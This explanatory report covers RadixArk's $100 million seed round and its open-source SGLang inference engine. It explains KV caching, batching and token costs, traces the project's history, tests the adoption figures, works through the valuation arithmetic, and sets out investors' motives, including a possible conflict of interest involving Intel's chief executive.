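# RadixArk's launch with $100 million in seed funding at a $400 million valuation

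## What RadixArk does and the terms needed to follow it

RadixArk is a company in Palo Alto, California, that builds software for running and training large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. On 5 May 2026, it announced that it had raised $100 million in seed funding at a post-money valuation of $400 million. The venture capital firm Accel led the round, and Spark Capital co-led it. RadixArk plans to spend the money on SGLang, support for new kinds of models and chips, and large-scale infrastructure for running and training models. SGLang is a free program that RadixArk co-founder Ying Sheng created with others in 2023.

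A seed round is a young company's first substantial sale of shares to investors. The post-money valuation is the value those investors put on the whole company, including the cash they have just added. SGLang is open source, meaning its licence lets anyone use, read, change and redistribute the code, including for commercial purposes. A business can therefore run SGLang without paying RadixArk.

The company maintains two such programs. SGLang is an inference engine, which runs a trained model to produce answers. It takes in requests, schedules them on the chips and returns the model's output. The other program, Miles, further trains existing models. RadixArk plans to sell a layer on top of both, which its announcement describes only as managed infrastructure and tooling. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, AMD back $100M round for AI tooling startup RadixArk* (2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal,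 adds that customers will be able to use it to host models in the cloud. In Accel's statement on the deal, *Our Investment in RadixArk*, Zhou and Fang (2026) call support for the two free projects the company's primary goal and say new commercial products will come later, "over time".

All of this is useful mainly to people who run models on chips they own or rent. Someone who buys answers from OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't choose an engine. The choice arises with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for others to run. Use of these models has grown quickly. Clyburn (2026), in *vLLM vs. SGLang*, an article for the software company Red Hat, reports that they handled almost 80% of production tokens on Vercel's AI Gateway in September 2026, up from less than 10% in December 2025. One gateway's traffic may not resemble the whole market's, but a shift that large in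 nine months is still meaningful evidence of growth.

### From prompt to answer

When a user types a question into a chatbot, software first cuts the text into tokens, pieces that are often part of a word. The model uses these tokens to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. A 500-token reply usually takes about 500 runs.

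Done literally, this would waste a great deal of work, because every run would process the whole text again from the first word. Nearly all of these models are transformers, whose layers each have a step called attention that lets the newest token draw on the earlier ones. For every token, the layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. It compares the newest token with the keys of all the earlier tokens to set how much weight each gets, then mixes their values in those proportions. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the answer grows, so the software can store them in memory, in what is called the KV cache, instead of recomputing them. According to *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, the arithmetic that attention needs to write an answer grows with the cube of the answer's length without the cache and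 with the square of its length with it.

With the cache, the work has two stages. In prefill, the model processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel and fills the cache with their keys and values. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, adding each new token's key and value to the cache in every layer.

The cache takes up a lot of memory. How To Scale Your Model uses the example of LLaMA 2-13B, an older model whose 13 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) occupy 26 gigabytes. Each token of text adds about 0.8 megabytes of cache, so a conversation of 8,192 tokens needs 6.7 gigabytes, and four such conversations need more memory than the model itself. Later designs cut the cache per token severalfold by sharing keys and values within a layer, but the cache still grows with every token of prompt and answer.

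The two stages cause two different waits for the user. SemiAnalysis' *Latency*, a glossary entry from a firm that benchmarks AI chips, separates the time to the first token, which comes from queueing and prefill, from the pauses between later tokens, which come from decode. Latency is how long one user waits. Throughput is the number of tokens the whole system produces per second for all users. An operator wants low latency and high throughput, but beyond a certain point, improving one worsens the other.

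### Why memory limits decode

A chip must fetch numbers from memory before it can do arithmetic on them, and it can fetch only a limited number of bytes per second. Whether the arithmetic or the fetching takes longer depends on how many operations the chip performs on each byte it fetches.

In prefill, the chip loads a parameter once and applies it to every token in the prompt, perhaps a thousand of them, so arithmetic is usually the limit. In decode for a single user, the chip applies the parameter to only one token and must load it again for the next, so the arithmetic units are idle most of the time. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* gives the memory of NVIDIA's H100 chip as 80 gigabytes and its read speed as about 3.3 terabytes a second, so reading the whole memory once takes about 24 milliseconds. If parameters and cache filled the memory, and every token required one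 full read, a user could get at most about 42 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic.

The usual solution is batching, in which the engine decodes many requests together so that one read of the parameters serves all of them. How To Scale Your Model calculates the batch size at which arithmetic becomes the limit on Google's TPU v5e chip. The chip can do about 240 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so with parameters in the common 16-bit format, the batch must reach roughly 240 tokens. A single prompt of ordinary length has more tokens than that, but decoding handles one token per request at each step, so it needs about 240 simultaneous requests.

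Batching does nothing for the cache, however. Every request has its own, and the chip must read all of it for each new token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that this part of decode stays limited by memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read its memory) whatever the batch size, on essentially all current accelerators. For small batches the shortest possible time for one step of decode is therefore:

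time per step = (size of parameters + number of requests × cache per request) ÷ memory bandwidth

The table applies this to LLaMA 2-13B running on eight TPU v5e chips, which have about 128 gigabytes of combined memory, with 8,192 tokens of text per request. The right-hand columns show the figures if the cache were a fifth of the size. All the figures are theoretical best cases from How To Scale Your Model, and real systems fall short of them.

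| Requests in the batch | Memory needed, full cache | Time per step | Tokens per second, all users | Memory needed, small cache | Time per step | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 GB | 5 ms | 201 | 27 GB | 4 ms | 240 |
| 16 | 133 GB | 20 ms | 788 | 47 GB | 7 ms | 2,212 |
| 64 | 455 GB | 69 ms | 923 | 112 GB | 17 ms | 3,757 |
| 240 | 1,634 GB | 249 ms | 964 | 348 GB | 53 ms | 4,529 |

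With the full cache, memory runs out at about 16 requests, by which point throughput has almost stopped rising. With the small cache, 64 requests fit, and the same chips produce nearly five times as many tokens per second as they do with 16 requests and the full cache. Each user's tokens also arrive slightly faster. Batching 64 requests instead of running one with the small cache multiplies total output by almost 16, but each user waits four times as long between tokens.

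The engine affects cost by controlling which requests go into a batch, when a long prompt may interrupt decoding, and what stays in the cache. SGLang in particular can reuse cached work from one request in another. All of these affect how much useful output each read of memory yields, though the engine cannot change the chip's bandwidth or the model's design. Hardware trends are likely to make the memory bottleneck worse. Ma and Patterson, two Google engineers, report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) that the arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's chips (in 64-bit operations) rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022 while memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold, and they expect the gap to keep widening.

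### What a token costs

An operator pays for a chip by the hour, whether or not it is busy. The cost of its output follows from a simple division, which SemiAnalysis' *Cost per million tokens* gives in an equivalent form:

dollars per million tokens = hourly price of the chip ÷ millions of tokens it produces per hour

For example, if a chip rents for $4 an hour and produces 2,500 tokens a second, it produces 9 million tokens an hour, at a cost of about $0.44 per million. If better software doubles throughput to 5,000 tokens a second for the same rent, the cost halves to about $0.22. RadixArk says that SGLang produces trillions of tokens a day for users such as Google, Microsoft and xAI. At the original speed in this example, a trillion tokens would cost about $440,000, and doubling the throughput would save half of that.

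The two stages of a request have very different costs, so a figure for cost per token means little unless it specifies which tokens it counts. *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026) estimates the costs for a model of 8 billion parameters on a chip that rents for $2.50 an hour. Prefill runs at about 15,000 tokens a second and decode at about 3,000, which gives $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.23 per million output tokens.

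A cost per token also means little unless the traffic is known. In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, Patil (2026) measured the cost of running a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on a single H100 at $6.98 an hour. The engine was vLLM, SGLang's main free rival, with reuse of cached prompts switched off. A million output tokens cost $7.60 at one request per second, $0.79 at ten and $0.37 at 25, and the cost levelled out at $0.31 at around 100. Few operators could take the last part of that saving, because the typical user's wait for the first token rose from about a tenth of a second at 25 requests per second to more than two and a half seconds at 100.

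Patil's results also suggest that a faster engine saves money for operators with heavy traffic, but almost none for a company whose chips are mostly idle. Compressing the same model's numbers to 8 bits raised its maximum throughput by 31%, which cut the cost at full load from $0.31 to $0.24. At one request per second, both versions cost $7.60 because the chip was underused most of the time. The speed-up came from compression rather than the engine, but a faster engine would affect costs in the same way.

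The choice of chip affects both parts of the formula, the hourly cost and the number of tokens produced per second. NVIDIA, which has invested in RadixArk through its venture arm, says its newer GB300 chip costs $2.65 an hour and the older H200 costs $1.41. But it puts the cost per million tokens at $0.12 for the GB300 and $4.20 for the H200, based on speeds of 6,000 and 90 tokens a second. NVIDIA sells both chips and chose this comparison. SemiAnalysis cautions that such figures are comparable only if the workload, speed per user, cache use and cost assumptions match. The same caution applies to any claim that one engine is cheaper than another.

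### Why training needs an inference engine too

Post-training is further training of an already trained model, to improve its behaviour or its skill at something such as mathematics or programming. Much of it now uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a checking program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Each complete attempt is a rollout. The model generates a rollout token by token, which is ordinary decode, and *SortedRL* (2026) notes that memory bandwidth limits this just as it does when a model serves users. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, note that developers generate rollouts with the same inference engines they use for deployment. In their measurements,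 rollouts took 49% of the time in a training step, and 58% when the answers were longer; earlier studies they cite found shares from about 70% to more than 90%. *TAILROLL* (2026) found 50% to 76%. The share depends on the task and the length of the answers, but in all these measurements about half the time or more was spent generating text, so a faster engine shortens training as well. In training, unlike in serving a chatbot, the engine that generates the rollouts and the software that learns from them should assign the same probability to each token. Gholipour and colleagues warn that small numerical differences between the two can distort the training even when both hold identical parameters.

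## How the SGLang research project became a company

### From Vicuna to SGLang

The people who wrote SGLang had already released a chatbot together, Vicuna, in March 2023. Its developers further trained Meta's language model LLaMA, partly on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared through a browser plug-in called ShareGPT. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the Future*, Wei-Lin Chiang, one of the developers, remembers Vicuna as "just a fun project" that worked surprisingly well. The group bought a web domain to publish a blog post and a demonstration, and later went by the domain's name, LMSYS (for Large Model Systems).

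LMSYS used FastChat, software for training, running and evaluating chatbots, for Vicuna's release and for Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. Lianmin Zheng, then a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, led or co-led all of these projects and SGLang, according to Zheng's *Become a sponsor to Lianmin Zheng*. Ying Sheng, then a doctoral student at Stanford, co-wrote the work on both Vicuna and Chatbot Arena. Zheng and Sheng also helped write the paper behind the rival engine vLLM.

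The first SGLang paper appeared in December 2023. The code repository dates from 8 January 2024, and the team introduced the project on the LMSYS blog nine days later. The name stands for Structured Generation Language because the project began as both a small programming language inside Python, for writing programs that call a model many times, and an engine to run those programs quickly. The engine became the main product. The repository's current description, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, is of a "high-performance serving framework" and does not mention the language.

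The *SGLang* paper lists 12 authors and marks Zheng and Sheng as equal contributors. Five of the 12 were at Stanford and four at Berkeley. The other three were Liangsheng Yin of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Jeff Huang of Texas A&M, and Cody Hao Yu, who worked independently. The senior authors included Ion Stoica and Joseph Gonzalez of Berkeley and Clark Barrett and Christos Kozyrakis of Stanford.

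Early use of SGLang was modest. In January 2024, *Fast and Expressive LLM Inference with RadixAttention and SGLang* (Zheng and colleagues, 2024) listed only two adopters: the online demonstration of LLaVA, a model that reads images, and DSPy, a toolkit for building programs around language models. Chatbot Arena then began using SGLang for some of its open-weight models. *SGLang* (2023) notes that traffic to some of them was so low that one running copy of the engine per model was enough.

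### A Berkeley lab or a nonprofit

Accounts of SGLang's origin differ. The Romanian business site StartupCafe.ro, citing a TechCrunch report, says SGLang began in Stoica's lab at UC Berkeley and calls RadixArk a spin-off from that lab. RadixArk says SGLang was "incubated at LMSys", a nonprofit founded by researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and other universities.

Good evidence supports the Berkeley version. Stoica and Gonzalez supervised Zheng's doctorate, both co-wrote the paper, and Sheng was a visiting researcher with them in 2023 and 2024. Stoica has co-founded several companies, including Databricks and Anyscale, so a commercial spin-off fits the lab's history. But this version leaves out Stanford, which had more authors on the paper than Berkeley did. The paper's acknowledgments list support from the Stanford Center for Automated Reasoning and 11 outside donors, including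 Google, Intel and Microsoft.

The company's version rightly credits the group but gets the chronology slightly wrong. LMSYS says it began in 2023 as a collaboration between five universities and incorporated as a nonprofit only in September 2024. By then SGLang had been public for eight months. The two versions are compatible if "LMSys" means the informal group. Researchers at Berkeley and Stanford built SGLang together, published it under the LMSYS name, and later put it under the nonprofit that some of them set up.

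### The founders

Sheng is RadixArk's chief executive. 凤凰网's *盛颖创办RadixArk，江西女生撑起25亿估值* (2026), a profile from the Chinese news site also known as ifeng, traces her path from Jiujiang, in Jiangxi province, where she taught herself to program from blogs and online forums. In 2011 she won a silver medal in China's national programming olympiad for school students. She studied at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Columbia before her doctorate at Stanford, and SGLang grew out of the last two years of that doctorate. She then worked at Databricks, a data and AI company, and at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, where she co-led the inference team. According to the profile, she took both jobs to spread the use of SGLang.

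Sheng remembers her time at xAI, which then had about 100 employees, as one of the happiest periods of her life. She says she left because demand from SGLang's users was growing so fast that she could not meet it without working on the project full time. She left two months before her first xAI shares would have vested. This is her own account, without comment from anyone else at xAI. Giving up the shares makes it more believable, although she was leaving to run her own company, and founders normally hold a large stake in theirs. SGLang certainly had a backlog. Ecosyste.ms counted 2,078 open issues in its repository in late January 2026, though any large open-source project collects many of these.

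Banghua Zhu, the chief technology officer, studied electronic engineering at Tsinghua University and then went to Berkeley, where Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao advised him. In 2023 he co-founded Nexusflow, an AI assistant company that NVIDIA later bought. He had worked with Zheng and Sheng on the Chatbot Arena paper, but he is not one of the SGLang paper's 12 authors.

RadixArk says it was founded by SGLang's "creators and core maintainers", but only one of its two founders, Sheng, co-wrote the original paper. Zheng, the other lead author, also went to xAI and led its inference team, according to a speaker biography for the Linux Foundation. By November 2026 Zheng was working at Meta, according to the speaker list for SGLang's annual summit.

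### What "launch" means here

RadixArk had existed for about nine months when it announced its launch in May 2026. 凤凰网 dates Sheng's departure from xAI to July 2025, while StartupCafe.ro, drawing on her LinkedIn post, says she left in August to become RadixArk's chief executive. August fits better with the story about the shares, since she had joined xAI in October 2024. It may also be that she decided to leave in July and her last day was in August. The company's name combines RadixAttention, SGLang's method for reusing cached work, with an ark, meant as a vessel for AI infrastructure.

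In November 2025 RadixArk released the code of Miles, its training software. In January 2026 the press was already reporting a valuation of $400 million. In March, RadixArk and the SGLang project hosted an evening event during GTC, NVIDIA's developer conference. Developers also taught a hands-on lab there, with a live demonstration of SGLang generating text inside a Miles training run (LMSYS, 2026). In April, on the day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model, SGLang and Miles both supported it. According to 凤凰网, they were the first open-source combination able to both run and train the model.

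The press release of 5 May 2026 announced the funding, the investors and the company's plans. The company and its software already existed by then, and any popularity SGLang had before mid-2025 came from the work of the research group and its volunteers.

### Checking the adoption figures

RadixArk bases much of its case on how widely people already use SGLang. According to the launch release, SGLang processes trillions of tokens a day and runs on "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs, the chips that run most large models. The figure in SGLang's documentation is more than 400,000 GPUs, with no explanation of who counted them or how. Counting them would be hard because anyone can download and run SGLang without telling its developers.

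A simple division at least shows whether the token and chip figures fit together:

tokens per second per GPU = tokens per day ÷ 86,400 seconds ÷ number of GPUs

One trillion tokens a day across 400,000 GPUs is about 29 tokens a second for each GPU, which is very low. The cost example in the previous section used 2,500 tokens a second for one chip, and even NVIDIA's figure for its older H200 chip, 90 tokens a second, is three times as high. The table extends the calculation to larger totals and shows how many fully busy GPUs would be needed at each of those two speeds.

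| Tokens per day | Average per GPU, if 400,000 share the work | GPUs needed at 2,500 tokens a second | GPUs needed at 90 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 29 per second | 4,600 | 129,000 |
| 3 trillion | 87 per second | 14,000 | 386,000 |
| 9 trillion | 260 per second | 42,000 | 1,157,000 |

So the figures do not contradict each other. If most users run very large models on older chips, 3 trillion tokens a day could keep nearly all of the 400,000 GPUs busy. If they run small models on modern chips, about 1% of the GPUs could produce a trillion tokens a day. The true total may also be much higher than a few trillion, since 400,000 GPUs running at 2,500 tokens a second would produce about 86 trillion a day.

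More likely, "deployed" covers more than the chips actively processing users' requests. It could include every GPU in a cluster where SGLang is installed, even if the cluster also runs other engines, and chips that sit idle outside peak hours. It could also include chips used for training. The project's introductory page on GitHub, which hosts its code, describes SGLang as a tool for generating rollouts for "many frontier models", and a developer may or may not count those tokens as production. It is also unclear whether the total includes the tokens in users' prompts. The current wording, "generating", suggests output only, but an older version of the page for SGLang used "serving", which could cover both.

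That older version also suggests that the token figure is a rough order of magnitude, not a regular measurement. It links to a development plan for the first half of 2025, so it probably predates RadixArk, and it already contains the claim that SGLang handles "trillions of tokens" every day. The same phrase appears in the launch release of May 2026. Either nobody updated the number or usage barely grew in that time, which is hard to believe given the growth of open-weight models.

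### What the named users confirm

The ten companies in the launch release are Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Oracle, AMD, Nebius, LinkedIn, xAI, Thinking Machines Lab and humans&. The release does not specify what any of them uses SGLang for or how much they use it. Evidence from outside RadixArk that they use SGLang is stronger for some than for others.

NVIDIA packages SGLang for its customers. Its *SGLang Release 26.06* is a ready-to-run version of the engine, with a list of supported chips and known faults. In December 2025, an NVIDIA team announced on the LMSYS blog that it had connected its model-compression tool to SGLang. NVIDIA would probably not do this work if few of its customers wanted SGLang, but the work doesn't show how much NVIDIA itself uses the engine.

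Google has also contributed engineering work to SGLang. In July 2026, LMSYS (2026) announced a partnership with Google Cloud to run SGLang on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Google's engineers wrote some of the low-level code with RadixArk and other contributors. The aim is for new open models to run on TPUs on the same day as on GPUs. This, too, is evidence that Google wants its cloud customers to have SGLang, but it doesn't show that Google uses SGLang for its own Gemini models.

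xAI's use has the most direct testimony. Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI, calls SGLang "a crucial part of the infrastructure at xAI". Babuschkin has invested in RadixArk, and the quotation comes from RadixArk's own press release, which would normally be reasons for doubt. But since SGLang's two lead authors both had leading roles in xAI's inference team, it would be surprising if xAI had not used it. Babuschkin speaks in the past tense, however, and does not say whether xAI still depends on it.

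Glenn's Digital Garden's *SGLang* (2026), a page on a personal site of technical notes, reports second-hand that Microsoft's AI division used SGLang in fine-tuning a model called MAI-Thinking-1. That would be a use in training, which is different from using SGLang to answer the public's questions.

Several of the other names also have links to RadixArk. AMD is an investor, as are John Schulman and Soumith Chintala of Thinking Machines Lab and Eric Zelikman of humans&. These investors are well placed to judge whether SGLang is good, but they also gain if others think so. The evidence makes it very likely that major companies use and support SGLang, but it doesn't confirm how much they use it or that any of them pays RadixArk.

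### Who controls SGLang now

RadixArk does not own SGLang the way a software company usually owns its product. The code is in the SGLang project's GitHub account under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows people to build even closed-source products on it. The project cannot withdraw that licence from versions already released. GitHub users had made 4,195 copies of the repository by late January 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms. If RadixArk took the project in a direction other users disliked, those users could continue developing a copy under a different name.

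The nonprofit LMSYS hosts SGLang. LMSYS says on its *Donations* page that gifts pay for computing and open-source development, and that it needs many donors to keep its status as a public charity under US tax law. Its listed donors include NVIDIA, AMD, Google Cloud and Nebius, but not RadixArk. Another LMSYS project, Chatbot Arena, has already become a separate company, LMArena, which Stoica co-founded. LMSYS lists Chatbot Arena as "graduated" but does not list SGLang that way.

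Not all of the maintainers, who decide which changes go into the code, work for RadixArk. StartupCafe.ro reports that only part of the team moved to the company. Yineng Zhang, whom AI Engineer's *Yineng Zhang* describes as a core maintainer, is senior director of inference at Together AI, which sells access to open models and so may compete with RadixArk for customers. Having maintainers at different companies gives some protection against any one firm taking over the project, since some of them would have reason to object to a change that helped RadixArk at Together AI's expense.

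In practice, RadixArk and the project are still very close. LMSYS presented the SGLang Summit 2026 in San Francisco in November, and RadixArk was one of dozens of sponsors. But Sheng and Zhu were scheduled to give the opening keynote, on the project's future direction, with the SGLang and RadixArk teams. The LMSYS blog published the announcement of the Google partnership, which quoted Sheng on RadixArk's mission. RadixArk has $100 million, part of which it has promised to spend on SGLang, while LMSYS depends on donations. Regardless of which account holds the code, whoever pays the most developers will probably have the most influence over what SGLang becomes.

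## The $100 million round: price, timing and investors

RadixArk's launch release gives little beyond the $100 million raised, the $400 million post-money valuation and the investors' names. A lead investor normally negotiates the price, and the smaller investors accept it. The $400 million valuation therefore came mostly from bargaining between RadixArk and the venture firm Accel, and perhaps Accel's co-lead, Spark Capital.

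### What the price implies

Because the post-money figure includes the new cash, two calculations follow from it:

pre-money valuation = $400 million − $100 million = $300 million

investors' stake = $100 million ÷ $400 million = 25%

Investors valued RadixArk at $300 million before adding their $100 million. They were paying for a team that knows SGLang's code unusually well, and for the chance that the code's popularity will eventually produce revenue. The valuation can't be the price of the code itself, because anyone may copy it for free.

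The 25% figure is correct only if the whole $100 million bought new shares at a single price, and there is some reason to doubt that. StartupCafe.ro, citing TechCrunch, says RadixArk had earlier raised money from angel investors (individuals who put their own money into very young companies), including Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan. RadixArk lists Tan among the sources of the $100 million and quotes him calling himself an "early investor", so the total may include the angels' money.

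Angels usually pay less per share because they take more risk. Many of them sign a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity), under which they pay immediately and receive shares at the next priced round, often at a discount. A dollar invested at half the round's price buys twice as many shares, so:

investors' stake = (money paid at full price + 2 × money paid at half price) ÷ post-money valuation

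In its release, RadixArk does not say how much the angels invested or at what price. The table uses a hypothetical $10 million invested at half price to show how much the amount and price could matter.

| Case | Paid at full price | Paid at half price | Investors' stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounted angel money | $100 million | $0 | 25% |
| The $100 million includes the angels' $10 million | $90 million | $10 million | 27.5% |
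| The angels' $10 million came on top of the $100 million | $100 million | $10 million | 30% |

In all three cases, the founders and staff keep at least 70% of the company, including any shares reserved for future employees. Their stake would fall below 70% only if the angel round were much larger or the price much lower.

The $100 million is a lot for a software team but not for a company that rents many chips. At $4 an hour per chip, the rent in the earlier cost example, it would keep about 2,850 chips running for a year if RadixArk spent nothing on salaries. That is less than 1% of the 400,000 GPUs on which SGLang reportedly runs. RadixArk says it will use the money to build "large-scale" infrastructure. If that means renting chips and hosting customers' models on them, RadixArk will probably need either customers who pay early or another funding round.

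### What the release leaves out

The release does not give each investor's share, the members of the board, RadixArk's revenue or the rights attached to the new shares. Those rights affect what the $400 million valuation means, because venture investors usually receive preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before anyone else if the company is sold. Suppose RadixArk's investors have the most common version, which lets them take either their $100 million or 25% of the sale price. If a buyer paid $200 million, 25% would be only $50 million, so they would take the $100 million. The founders and staff would own 75% of the shares but get half the money. The two options would be worth the same only at a sale price of $400 million.

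A preferred share with this protection is worth more than an ordinary one. A post-money valuation prices every share as if it were preferred, so it overstates the value of the founders' and employees' shares. This is true of most venture-backed companies, and nothing in the release suggests that RadixArk's terms are unusual.

### When investors agreed the price

In January 2026, TechCrunch reported that a round led by Accel had recently valued RadixArk at $400 million. Its sources were two people familiar with the matter, according to StartupCafe.ro. The May launch release gives the same valuation and lead investor. This was very probably one deal, which the parties agreed by January and announced in May, although Accel could in theory have led two rounds at the same valuation.

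Some details could have changed before the May release. StartupCafe.ro's account does not give the size of the round, mention Spark Capital or specify whether the $400 million included the new money. Companies often let more investors join at the agreed price after the lead has signed, so some of the investors named in the May release may have joined later.

The Wall Street Journal also reported the $400 million valuation on launch day, according to SiliconANGLE. This adds little independent confirmation, because Zhou and Fang say the Journal had the story exclusively, which usually means that the company or its investors gave it to the paper in advance. TechCrunch's unnamed sources are somewhat better evidence because its January report came without a coordinated announcement, but people familiar with a deal often work for one of the parties.

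If investors agreed the price in January or earlier, they did so before SGLang and Miles supported DeepSeek's V4 model on its release day in April, before the partnerships with Google and Intel later in the year, and before most of the jump in the use of open-weight models on Vercel's gateway. The $400 million valuation is therefore a poor guide to what investors would pay for RadixArk in December 2026, and it was probably already out of date when the company announced it.

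### Who invested

RadixArk names 22 investors, 11 of them firms and 11 of them individuals. They have different reasons for wanting the company to succeed.

| Group | Investors | What they stand to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Venture funds and investment firms | Accel, Spark Capital, Salience Capital, A&E Investments, HOF Capital, Walden Catalyst Ventures, LDV Partners, WTT Investment | A rise in the value of RadixArk's shares |
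| Chip suppliers | NVentures (NVIDIA's venture arm), AMD, MediaTek | The same, plus better software for their chips |
| Chief executives of chip companies, as individuals | Lip-Bu Tan (Intel), Hock Tan (Broadcom) | A personal profit, with possible benefits for the companies they run |
| Founders and senior staff of AI and software companies | Igor Babuschkin, John Schulman, Soumith Chintala, Olivier Pomel, Thomas Wolf, William Fedus, Robert Nishihara, Eric Zelikman, Logan Kilpatrick | A personal profit, and for some of them a better engine for their own company |

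AMD invested as a company. Intel and Broadcom do not appear on the list of investors, but their chief executives, Lip-Bu Tan and Hock Tan, invested personally, and any profit on their shares goes to them rather than to their companies' shareholders. Kilpatrick's investment does not make Google an investor, though he leads product work on its Gemini models.

SiliconANGLE also names Databricks as an investor, but the release lists the backers twice and omits Databricks both times. The release may not be complete, since it introduces its list of individuals with "other investors include". An investment by Databricks is also plausible because Sheng used to work there and it is one of the companies Stoica co-founded. Databricks probably did invest, though the evidence for it is weaker than for the other names.

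Several people in the last group run young AI companies of the kind RadixArk hopes to serve. Schulman co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, Fedus co-founded Periodic Labs and Zelikman co-founded humans&. RadixArk argues that such "neo-labs" have to build their own software for training and running models from scratch, at great expense. A founder whose engineers would otherwise have to do this work can easily justify a small personal investment in RadixArk, even if the shares never pay off.

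### The investors' case for the deal

Zhou and Fang of Accel write that good open models are now widely available, so the hard part for AI developers has shifted from getting a capable model to adapting it, running it reliably and keeping control of it. The software for doing this well has mostly stayed inside a few leading labs. Accel expects that running models will become a core part of product development at every company, and that many companies will want shared, open tools for it.

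In the release, Spark Capital's Arpan Shah sees a risk that advanced AI becomes the private infrastructure of a handful of companies, and calls RadixArk "the counterweight". Sheng's stated goal is to make these systems "orders of magnitude cheaper", which would mean cutting costs at least a hundredfold. The release does not explain how SGLang or Miles would achieve that, or by when.

The growth in the use of open-weight models since the deal supports the first half of this case, but the evidence that companies also want to train their own models is thinner. Zhou and Fang's one example is Decagon, a company that makes AI customer-service agents, where they say models trained in-house handle 80% of the work. Decagon sells an AI product, so it has more reason than a bank or a retailer to train models and more people who can do it. A company that only wants to run an existing open model needs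 an inference engine but not Miles.

The larger gap in these arguments is that they explain why people would use SGLang and Miles, which they can do without paying, but not how RadixArk would make a profit. Investors need some of those users to pay RadixArk for something else, and Accel's statement gives no revenue, customer numbers or prices. This is normal at the seed stage, when investors are mostly betting on a team, but it means the $400 million valuation rests on a judgement about the team and the popularity of its software, with no published sales to support it.

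### Why chip companies pay for free software

Chip suppliers can gain from RadixArk even if it never makes a profit. Better software lowers the cost per token on their chips, which lets them charge more. Suppose two chips are equally capable, but an inference engine produces 5,000 tokens a second on the first and only 2,500 on the second, because nobody has adapted it properly. A customer comparing cost per token would pay:

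fair rent for the second chip = rent for the first × (2,500 ÷ 5,000)

If the first chip rents for $4 an hour, the second is worth only $2 until engineers fix the software, after which it is also worth $4. For 10,000 chips running all year, the extra $2 an hour comes to about $175 million, more than RadixArk's seed round. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a supplier might spend money on software that it then gives away. Economists call such products complements because when one becomes better or cheaper, demand for the other rises.

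Software also keeps many customers with NVIDIA. Fortune (2024) describes how NVIDIA built a large community of developers around CUDA, its system for programming its chips, which made it hard to persuade them to try alternatives. Some startups that challenged NVIDIA invested comparatively little in their own software. An engine that runs on every major chip reduces this problem. If a company's applications use SGLang, which handles the hardware, the company can change chips without rewriting much.

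Google makes this argument openly. In LMSYS's *RadixArk Joins Forces with Google to Bring Full SGLang Features to TPUs* (2026), Bill Jia, a Google vice president of engineering, says software should be "an open bridge rather than a lock-in mechanism". He says the partnership effectively removes the "migration tax", the burden of moving work from one kind of chip to another. Google wants customers to move from NVIDIA's GPUs to its TPUs, so it benefits when moving is easy. AMD and any other supplier with a small market share have the same motive.

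NVIDIA's motive is less obvious, since it could lose customers if an engine makes it easy to leave CUDA. But SGLang's code is free, and competitors will improve it whether or not NVIDIA invests. NVIDIA can at least make sure that SGLang runs as well as possible on its own chips. It also benefits when more companies run open models themselves, because they need to buy or rent chips, which today are often NVIDIA's. When companies pay to use Gemini instead, Google can do the work on its own TPUs.

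A shared engine also saves the suppliers work. If engineers had to adapt each of 20 important models to each of five chip families separately, they would have 100 jobs to do. With a common engine, they would ideally add each model and each chip family once, for a total of 25 jobs. In practice the saving is smaller, because the fastest results still require tuning a particular model for a particular chip, but it is large enough that competitors can sensibly fund the same project.

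The chip suppliers' money is weaker evidence for the $400 million valuation than Accel's and Spark's. NVIDIA's and AMD's participation suggests that they think SGLang is important, but it doesn't show that they expect RadixArk to be very profitable, because they would benefit from better free software anyway. Accel and Spark don't sell chips, so their willingness to pay this price is a better sign of what investors expect from the company itself.

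### The Intel collaboration

Intel provided a good example of these incentives on 12 November 2026, six months after the launch, when it announced that it would work with RadixArk to improve SGLang's performance on Intel's general-purpose processors (CPUs), GPUs and AI accelerators. The aims include running new models on Intel hardware on the day they are released and making full use of AMX, a part of Intel's CPUs that speeds up the matrix arithmetic in language models. RadixArk's launch announcement in May had named Intel's CPUs, but not its GPUs, among its examples of supported hardware.

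The two companies will put the improvements into the main public version of SGLang, so anyone who downloads it will get them and other contributors will help keep them working. If Intel had kept its own modified copy, its engineers would have had to update it every time SGLang changed. Intel gets better software for its chips, and RadixArk gets support for another supplier's hardware. The announcement includes no payments, deadlines or speed measurements, so it is evidence of cooperation but not of revenue or results.

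The collaboration is also a possible conflict of interest, because Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, personally invested in RadixArk. Walden Catalyst Ventures also invested, and Tan is one of its two founding managing partners, according to the firm's *Our Team* and Intel's biography of him. Intel's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026), a document for shareholders, lists a fund called A&E Investments LLC among Tan's affiliates, and RadixArk lists an investor called A&E Investments. They may be the same firm, but the matching name doesn't prove it. Intel's November announcement does not mention any of Tan's interests in RadixArk.

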